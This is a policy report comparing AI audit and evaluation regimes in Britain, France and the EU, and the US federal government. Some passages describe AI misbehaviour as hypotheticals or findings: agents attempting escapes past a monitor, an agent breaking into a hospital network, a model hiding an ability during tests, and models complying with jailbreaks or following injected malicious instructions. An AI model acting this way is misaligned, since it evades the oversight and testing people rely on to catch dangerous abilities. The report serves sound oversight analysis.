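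- **Professional certification** would show that the person leading the audit had the right training and followed a code of ethics.
- **Process certification** would show that the firm's method for measuring bias met a standard.
- **Accreditation** would show that the firm as a whole was competent to do such work.

The government decided to start with individual auditors rather than firms. Accreditors need agreed standards to judge a firm against, and standards for testing AI are still incomplete. If Britain accredited firms now, it might give official approval to methods that soon prove inadequate. A professional body can set out what an auditor should know and expel members who behave dishonestly, even while testing methods are changing.

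That order is sensible, but certified auditors can still do bad audits, as they did in Gujarat. Under the roadmap's main measures, companies would still choose and pay their own auditors.

UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible for a system and how the company reviews its risks. A company could meet the standard and still sell a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

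The roadmap promised four immediate actions:

| Problem | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| Quality | A consortium to develop a profession, with a code of ethics |
| Skills | A framework of the skills that auditors need |
| Access to information | Guidance on what companies should show their auditors |
| Innovation | An £11 million fund for new assurance methods |

The consortium is the clearest result so far. techUK's *One year on* (2026) says BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. techUK, whose members include companies that auditors would examine, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, work on measuring AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. These organisations know the field, but several have something to gain from the outcome.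 BCS already certifies professionals, and techUK's members would presumably prefer cheap audits. BCS says civil society groups will also take part, and they could press for stricter rules.

Access to information may be the hardest of the four problems, because guidance cannot oblige a company to show an auditor anything. If the recruitment firm refused to share its training data, the auditor could cite the guidance, but would then have to accept the refusal or resign. Buyers may have more influence. A hospital, for example, could refuse to buy the ranking tool until an auditor had seen the data. techUK reports that buyers are beginning to put AI governance into contracts, investors now ask for evidence of assurance, and insurers consider it when deciding what to cover.

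The government department that wrote the roadmap no longer exists in its old form. The fact sheet on the July reorganisation says where AISI and AI strategy went but does not mention assurance policy.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited companies that develop or supply AI tools already in use for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. It published its findings in November 2024.

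The auditors found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity. Others inferred an applicant's gender or ethnicity from their name, which is unreliable and may happen without the applicant ever knowing. Some companies also gathered far more personal information than they needed from job sites and social networks, then kept it indefinitely to build databases of possible candidates.

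The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. For example, it told them to collect less information, check their tools for bias and explain clearly to applicants how they used AI. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act, so the figure does not measure how many tools became fairer.

The companies consented to these audits. But the ICO can also compel an organisation to submit to an audit by issuing an assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018, and it can fine organisations that break data protection law. Companies know this when the ICO asks to audit them. AISI can make the same request, but it has no such powers if a company refuses.

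The ICO's powers concern personal data, which limits what it can examine. It could object if a recruitment firm guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names, but it would have much weaker grounds to object to a model that gave advice on building weapons without using personal data. It also presented its findings on recruitment tools in combined form, so a rejected applicant could not look up the tool that had ranked them.

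### The argument over a statute

Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but its government never introduced the planned bill. After the election, a witness told the UK Parliament that the government had described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

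Some peers have long wanted something broader. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) calls for a law applying common principles across the economy and rejects the present approach as voluntary and piecemeal. Lord Harper, a minister in the Conservative government that devised that approach, defended it in a debate in June. He opposes a single AI regulator and wants existing regulators to apply shared principles and weigh them against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

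At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Those that gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February mostly asked for more money and closer cooperation. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Regulators know their own powers well, but they also have an interest in keeping them.

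The committee was not persuaded. In its report of 14 September 2026 it concluded that British law mostly applies once someone puts an AI system to use, which leaves the user responsible for faults that only the developer could have prevented. It called for an AI bill that would:

- sort systems by risk, with lighter duties for harmless ones;
- ban some uses outright, after a public consultation;
- require approval before anyone could use certain high-risk systems;
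- make companies throughout the supply chain check for risks to human rights;
- create a single independent body that could set codes of practice, demand information and punish offenders.

The new body would also give people a single place to complain. At present, a nurse who suspects that an algorithm rejected her unfairly may have to work out whether her problem concerns data protection, equality law or employment. The proposal would help her more than AISI, whose problem is getting access to unreleased models. A body that both handled complaints and tested models would need staff who understand discrimination and staff who can test for weapons risks.

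The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines the banned systems as those able to seriously damage national security by disabling or evading human authorities. Evaluators would have to detect that ability before a system used it, which current tests cannot do reliably. The bill therefore also calls for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources needed to build such a system. It lacks government support, and such bills rarely become law.

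Ministers have moved closer to accepting that they may need new powers. In his October speech Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to help authorities identify and review serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also reports her concern that only the victims of incidents might have to report them. Under such a rule, if a developer caught its agent breaking into a hospital's network and stopped it before any damage occurred, the incident might go unreported because the hospital might never notice it.

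On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement in Manchester in November 2027. One of the four principles he proposed is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that AISI will publish proposed international standards. It also says that Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but companies can decline for now.

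Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Burnham has acknowledged the existing approach may not always be sufficient. But the government has not committed to an AI bill, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government missed the deadline for replying to the human rights committee.

A British law could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, allow AISI to say publicly when a developer refuses, and let a regulator delay a release after an alarming result. Companies might then launch later in Britain or not at all, which would deprive British hospitals and businesses of useful products. Britain would have more influence if other large markets adopted the same condition.

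Even a strict law of this kind might not have given AISI access to the model it missed in September. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States, so a condition on British sales would not have applied to it. Britain would still have needed the US government's agreement to test the model before criminals or hostile states could use it against British targets.

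## What has France set up, and what does EU law add?

France has a network of four public organisations that study and test AI, a voluntary certificate for companies that build it, and a long list of regulators for the EU's AI Act, but no single AI audit body. The European Commission's AI Office holds the power to examine the most capable models, and has been able to enforce the Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026.

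### Three early plans

A 2016 law gave the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, the task of studying the ethical questions that new digital technology raises. The CNIL held a public debate on algorithms and summarised it in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* (2017). The fourth of six recommendations in the English summary, *How can humans keep the upper hand?*, is to create a national platform to audit algorithms.

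In March 2018 a government mission led by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani published a national AI strategy, the first part of which dealt with economic policy. The official summary, Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), begins with data and argues that France and Europe need their own model of development and should not count on a "European Google". The full report also proposed a corps of sworn public experts who could audit algorithms and databases at the request of a court during a lawsuit or a regulator during an investigation. If a nurse sued over a rejected application, the court could then have had an expert examine the ranking tool.

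IFACI's *L'auditeur interne et les algorithmes d'IA* (2021), a guide from the French institute of internal auditors, lists sworn auditors, a public corps of experts and approved private firms among the possible solutions. In March 2021 it described all three as still under consideration. By then, France had spent more than three years considering whether to use public or private auditors and had not decided.

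The third plan was TransAlgo, a research project that Nozha Boujemaa led at Inria, the national computer science institute. The telecoms company Orange describes TransAlgo's approach as using algorithms to oversee other algorithms. For example, a program could send the nurse-ranking tool thousands of pairs of invented applications that differ only in a career break, then compare the rankings. Researchers can do this from outside if the company lets them submit applications, but they cannot force it to hand over its code or hiring records. By 2025 Inria was working with regulators through another project, RegalIA, led by Benoît Rottembourg.

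### PEReN, the technical unit

RegalIA's partner in government is PEReN, a unit of specialists in digital regulation at the economy ministry. The government created it in 2020, and it is the closest thing to what the CNIL had asked for. PEReN writes software, collects data and runs tests for regulators that can punish companies, but it has no power to punish them itself.

Its work on age checks for pornographic websites led to a rule. The sites had to keep children out, but adults were reluctant to show an identity card. In 2022 the CNIL, PEReN and a cryptographer at the École polytechnique built a demonstration of a more private check. The visitor takes a coded request from the site to an organisation that already knows their age, such as a bank, and brings back a signed confirmation. The site learns only that the visitor is an adult, and the bank does not learn which site asked. In October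 2024 Arcom, the media and online regulator, adopted a technical standard requiring sites to offer at least one check that works on this principle.

That was an engineering project, not an AI audit. But Arcom would have struggled to demand such a check if the sites could have replied that nobody knew how to build one. An AI regulator will often face the same reply, for instance when it asks a company to measure bias without collecting everyone's ethnicity.

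### Certifying how a company makes AI

LNE, the national testing laboratory, offers the French scheme that most resembles ordinary certification. LNE (2025) says it has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. In 2021 it published a standard for certifying a company's process. The standard covers four stages in the life of an AI system, and for the nurse-ranking tool an assessor might ask questions like these:

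| Stage | What an assessor might ask the recruitment firm |
|---|---|
| Design | Who decided what the ranking is for, and which uses did they rule out? |
| Development | Where did the hiring records come from, and who checked them? |
| Evaluation | Did the firm choose its tests and pass marks before it saw the results? |
| Maintenance | Who notices if the ranking gets worse after a hospital starts using it? |

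An audit of a process normally starts with the company's written procedures. The assessor then interviews the people who do the work and checks the records of some real projects to see whether staff follow those procedures. Suppose the company requires a bias test before every release. The assessor picks three releases from the past year and finds signed results for only two, because the third was rushed out to meet a customer's deadline. The company has broken its own process, even if the third release was fair.

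A firm can also follow every procedure and still produce an unfair tool, which is the main weakness of this kind of certificate. All three releases may have signed test results while the tool still ranks nurses lower for taking time off to raise children, because nobody thought to include career breaks in the test. Even a well-designed process lets some faults through. If the firm produces ten faulty versions in a year and its tests catch 90% of them, one still reaches the hospitals. The certificate gives a buyer a reason to expect fewer faults, but a hospital would need a test of the tool itself to know whether its own version is fair.

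Process certification suits some companies well. Axionable, a consultancy that builds AI for clients, has held the LNE certificate. A firm like that may build a different system for each customer, so certifying every system would be slow and expensive. Its customers mostly want to know whether the firm works carefully.

A process certificate is much less informative about a frontier model. When developers start training a large model, they cannot fully predict what it will be able to do. Two models made by the same careful process may therefore have quite different dangerous abilities, even though their documents would look much the same.

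### INESIA

On 31 January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, the government launched INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. Its members are LNE, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Two government offices steer it: the economy ministry's directorate for business (DGE) and the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security for the Prime Minister. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* notes that the institute has no legal personality, so it exists only through its members.

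The members had worked together before. LNE and Inria agreed in May 2024 to set up an AI evaluation programme, with a centre for research, experiments and "control activities", according to LNE's *AI* (2024). But INESIA took a year to publish a plan. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* describes a roadmap for 2026 and 2027 with eleven projects in four groups:

| Group | Planned work |
|---|---|
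| Support for regulators | Testing tools for the authorities that enforce the AI Act; quarterly briefings on the Act; a library for checking detectors of AI-generated content; methods for testing the security of AI products |
| Severe risks | Evidence on systemic risks; tests of AI agents; work with other countries' institutes |
| Performance and reliability | Open competitions on particular evaluation tasks |
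| Shared work | Research monitoring, yearly scientific meetings, and the software and hardware for running tests |

The project on detectors meets a need, because a detector that sounds accurate may be nearly useless. Suppose one catches 95% of AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are AI-generated, it will correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 1,980, so about two-thirds of the posts it flags will be genuine. A regulator that relied on the 95% figure could accuse many innocent people. PEReN and ANSSI plan to build the library with help from Viginum, the agency that monitors foreign interference online, and to publish it as open-source software.

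The security project, SEPIA, which ANSSI has led since 2025, may come closest to a true audit scheme. The partners are listing known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, and plan to develop penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a product. LeMagIT expects outside auditors to carry out those tests, probably with certification from ANSSI. France already certifies ordinary security products in a similar way and, unlike LNE's certificate, that certification depends on the results of attacking the product. A licensed private laboratory carries out the attack, which takes about 25 working days in the simplest version of the scheme, and ANSSI reviews the report before it issues a certificate.

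INESIA wants to provide a counterweight to developers' own analyses of severe risks. LeMagIT argues that people must generally rely on what developers say about cyberattacks and about nuclear, chemical and biological threats. That overlooks the British and American institutes, which test for some of these dangers. But the French government would still have to rely largely on developers if it has no tests of its own and the other institutes keep their detailed results secret.

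INESIA's results so far are modest compared with that plan. LeMagIT found no public dates for the most important deliverables. The members' joint work includes *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of cyber risks to AI that ANSSI wrote with the other three members, as well as the CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including Germany and Canada, co-signed the English version. French evaluators also took part in a joint exercise in which the international network of AI institutes compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. This work builds useful methods and contacts, but it falls far short of testing an unreleased model for a dangerous ability.

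INESIA's funding is hard to trace because each member has its own budget. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme is separate from INESIA's budget. Even if Inria spent the full amount in one year, it would be less than a quarter of what Britain's AISI appears to receive annually.

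### A network or a single institute?

France's network was quick to create and makes good use of existing skills. ANSSI knows how to license laboratories, LNE knows how to measure, and Inria has researchers. AISI, by contrast, had to recruit its technical staff from companies and universities in a very competitive market. If a future French government lost interest in INESIA, the four members would still have their people and methods, whereas closing AISI would scatter a team that took three years to build.

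A network is weaker when something urgent comes up. If a developer offers two weeks of access to an unreleased model, AISI's director can reassign staff the same day. French officials would first have to settle which member signs the confidentiality agreement, whose computers hold the model and whose researchers put their other work aside. If that took five working days, half the access period would be gone.

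Developers may also prefer to deal with one well-known team. At a press conference reported in Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, said the central problem is access, because evaluators depend on developers to share information such as a model's weights. He wants France to develop its own private tests so that developers have something to gain from talking to the people who run them. AISI won much of its access this way. The method works only if the tests are better than the developer's own, and the developer can still refuse to cooperate.

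INESIA's members do not need permission to test models whose weights are public, including some from the French company Mistral AI, and can examine them with full white-box access. They could build their skills on these models while they negotiate access to closed ones. This would help less with the most dangerous abilities, which have tended to appear first in closed models.

Mistral's success also creates a conflict of interest. The DGE's job is to help French business grow, and it jointly steers the institute that may have to test the country's leading AI company. A government document, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), presents INESIA as a means of creating trust within a strategy to make France an AI power. Those two aims conflict if a French product does badly in a test. Britain has a similar problem, because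 the department that houses AISI also promotes AI, but Britain has no domestic developer of comparable importance to protect.

The network structure therefore seems well suited to developing methods and helping regulators, but poorly suited to testing a frontier model at short notice. France could keep the network and put one member in charge of urgent tests, with authority to borrow staff from the other three.

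On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments agreed that their bodies for evaluating advanced models would cooperate more closely. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) notes that the declaration named no projects or funding. The article also calls INESIA a "future" institute, although it had launched almost 18 months earlier.

In November President Emmanuel Macron announced a wider call for independent evaluations, backed by several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Libnanews' *Segurança internacional da IA* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut models down. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, which could reduce the secrecy that makes voluntary testing in Britain so hard to judge, since readers could see which models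 had no entry. But the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties.

### What the AI Office can do

Under EU law, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office, so France cannot set up a rival supervisor for them. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

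The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American state laws. The developer must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but does not need the Office's approval before release.

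Suppose the Office suspects that the invented chatbot company has understated its model's ability to help with weapons. An investigation could go through these stages:

1. The Office asks the company for documents and information, and may hold informal talks first. A formal request has to state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through the company's interface or by deeper technical means, including source code.
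3. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Office can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. False answers and refusals of access can also bring a fine.

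AISI lacks these powers, so a developer that ignores its requests loses some goodwill. Ignoring the AI Office could lead to a large fine and the loss of the European market. But the Office still needs people who can test a frontier model once it has access, and France and Germany have said they want to strengthen its expertise. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. This could become the most important job for INESIA's members, because they would be using the Commission's right of access instead of relying on the developer's goodwill.

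There is little public evidence of how the Office has used its powers. The Act does not require it to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may not learn how many it has sent or to which companies. In September, *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and described the tests as the first checks under the Act. If that is right, the EU began checks within weeks of getting its powers. However, the report comes from a small news site and deserves caution until ENISA or the Commission confirms it.

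### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

The Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but does not require an outsider to do it. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they follow the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

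Under the safety chapter, the developer of a model with systemic risk runs its own tests and, with two exceptions, also brings in qualified independent evaluators to test the model.

The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. If the chatbot company releases a smaller and cheaper version of an assessed model, and the new version scores no higher on any relevant dangerous ability, a full outside evaluation would add little. This is sensible, but it relies on the company's own comparison. If a model hid an ability during the company's tests, it could also be excused from the outside tests that might have found it.

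The second exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a search could fail even if the developer made it in good faith. It could also fail because the developer offered too little money, too little time or terms that a careful evaluator would refuse. The Office could distinguish these cases only by looking at what the developer offered and whom it turned down.

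Under the Code, the developer sends the Office a report with each model. The report includes any reports from outside evaluators or explains why the developer didn't use them. The developer still picks and pays the evaluator, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors under the old rules, but a public authority with the power to fine the company can now read the result.

Under the Code, developers also agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to take legal action against those who test the models in good faith and follow the agreed rules. These evaluators don't need a contract for a full audit, so a university team could look for problems that the paid evaluator was not asked about.

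### Who supervises the AI Act in France?

French authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build on these models. In September 2025 the government presented a plan that divides the work among existing regulators, at least 16 by LeMagIT's count. The DGCCRF, the consumer protection and anti-fraud authority, coordinates them and acts as the contact point. The CNIL takes the largest share of the sensitive uses, including biometrics and recruitment. The banking regulator covers credit scoring, the medicines agency covers medical devices, and Arcom shares responsibility for manipulative and AI-generated content. ANSSI and PEReN provide technical help to all of them.

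The plan needed an act of Parliament to take full effect, because a minister cannot give the CNIL new powers to inspect and fine companies just by listing it. Delay would leave the AI Act's existing bans, such as the one on most uses of emotion recognition at work, with little force, because no authority in France could punish anyone for breaking them. It would matter less for recruitment tools and other high-risk systems, since the EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027.

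The 16 regulators depend heavily on PEReN and ANSSI because few of them can afford their own team of AI testers. If PEReN traced complaints about the nurse-ranking tool to the underlying model, the CNIL could not use the Act's rules for general-purpose models to order the chatbot company to fix it. The CNIL would have to pass the evidence to the AI Office in Brussels, and meanwhile could act only against the recruitment firm.

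## What has the United States set up at federal level?

The federal government has a small centre that tests AI models, a voluntary accord with six companies, and several proposals in Congress that would make audits compulsory. The lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in November 2026 that none of those proposals had become law. A frontier developer can therefore still refuse an outside audit without breaking any federal audit rule.

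### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute could suggest improvements, but the companies could release a model regardless of what the institute found.

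That December the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking puzzles (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a small difference. On tasks that involved improving other machine-learning models, o1 scored 48% and the best comparison model scored 49%. The test showed that two governments could examine the same model together before release and publish their findings.

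In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess both foreign and American models, and to help resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The last task is in tension with the others, because an agency that defends companies against foreign rules may hesitate to publish their faults.

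In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in an American product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

CAISI's best-known reports compare Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In 2026 CAISI and Britain's AISI assessed Kimi K3 and again found that the Chinese model was less capable and had weak safeguards. These comparisons help buyers, but they also suit a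 government that wants customers to choose American AI, so the British institute's involvement makes the second one more credible.

CAISI cannot demand a model or delay a release. Its budget of about $10 million a year would pay for only 40 people at $250,000 each, far fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues recommend. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have established CAISI in statute. Without such a law, a future secretary could rename it again or close it.

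### Audit tools without a regulator

Two other federal bodies have worked out how to audit AI, though neither regulates it. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework with four parts, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each part lists questions for auditors to ask and procedures to follow. If a federal hospital used the nurse-ranking tool, an auditor would ask who is responsible for it, where the hiring records came from, how often the tool makes mistakes and who would notice if it got worse.

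The GAO itself used the framework in a 2024 audit of the Department of Homeland Security. It found that one of the two cybersecurity systems on the department's public list of AI systems wasn't AI. For the other, which searched reports of cyber threats for personal information, the department had fully followed only four of the 11 practices the GAO checked, and had not documented where the system's data came from. An audit like this can improve how an agency uses AI, but it doesn't cover an unreleased model inside a private company.

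In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, recommended that the government help write guidelines for AI auditors and require independent audits of high-risk systems. The closest the government has come to such a rule is for federal agencies' own AI. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test and assess their riskier systems before using them, and it kept a version of this requirement in 2025. Congress has not extended it to developers.

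### Voluntary reviews before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) links the order to fears about the models' hacking abilities.

A developer can decline a review, but a request from the White House may be hard to refuse. Britain's AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September, apparently because of such a request. Early access can help American officials protect government networks, but it is an audit only if they also reach a conclusion that people outside government can rely on.

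### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The main concerns are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
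2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external teams and ensures that someone fixes the problems they identify.

Suppose the invented chatbot company had signed. It has a monitor that should stop its AI agents from reaching outside networks. The internal team stages 200 escape attempts, and the monitor catches 190. The external auditor then writes 200 that the engineers have never seen, and the monitor catches only 120. The board committee now knows that the monitor is less reliable than the company's own tests suggested.

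The Accord requires the committee to make sure someone repairs the monitor but sets no deadline, so the company could release its next model first. Each company can choose its own auditor. According to Mondaq, the Accord sets no qualifications or test methods for auditors, does not require companies to publish audit results, and provides no penalties or supervising agency.

The standard for the audit is weak too. An auditor who asks whether controls work "as intended" judges them by the company's own intentions. If the chatbot company had intended its monitor to cover only its public products, the auditor could approve the monitor while agents inside the company went unmonitored. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, but they would be writing the rules for their own audits.

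Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair because the Accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB. The best case for the Accord's vagueness, made in Mondaq, is that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The Accord raises the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

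### What the signatories have done since

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that month that nothing released so far gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton has since said the group's first meeting set out a protocol for making sure companies carry out the Accord. The group has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

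One of its members, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a signatory that falsely advertised an independent audit, even though the Accord isn't binding. The commission would find it much harder to pursue a signatory that said nothing about its audit.

OpenAI says its November agreements with four outside assessors are part of keeping its promise under the Accord, and Anthropic has METR's evaluators working inside the company. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to include assessments like these, although each covers only a few questions.

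The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they plan to put their internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

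Under this timetable, companies would hire auditors up to a month before the standards for the controls exist. The board committee could also hold its first meeting before anyone has audited the controls against those standards, since even a limited AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks. A company could then meet the deadline without its directors learning much about whether the controls work.

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

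The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers catastrophic risk and was originally part of the Great American AI Act, a draft they released in June. That draft would have required audits twice a year by private organisations certified by CAISI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI quickly rejected the draft, partly because it would have overridden some state laws for three years, and the sponsors then split it up.

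The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside check and a new official to oversee them, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Both checks would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue and spending thresholds in the table are totals over three years.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
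|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no licence | An independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary |
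| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

In both cases the company chooses and pays the auditor. A compliance auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and its fee must not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report. These rules would stop an open bribe, but a company could still prefer auditors known for lenient reports, as the factories in Gujarat did. IVOs would face stricter tests of independence when they apply for a licence.

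Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in a statement that the thresholds spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. But neither check applies unless a developer exceeds both the revenue and the spending limit, so a company that spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would face neither, however dangerous its model. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

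The IVO would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as the use of an AI-assisted weapon or a cyberattack without human oversight.

That test could excuse careless behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. If its use in medical research is expected to save 1,000 lives a year, the benefits outweigh the risk, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented 90% of those expected deaths. A stricter law could also require every safeguard whose cost is reasonable.

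### From a finding to an order

If an IVO sends its report on the chatbot company on 1 March, the Under Secretary receives it at the same time as the company, so managers cannot soften it first. The company has until 15 March to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary can review whether the redactions go too far.

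If the IVO later learns something that invalidates its earlier approval, it must report this within seven days. This is an advantage over a yearly audit, because a new ability may appear a week after the auditor signs. The assessments also cover models that a company uses only internally.

The company would have to respond to the recommendations, but the bill doesn't directly require it to carry them out. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time. A company that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

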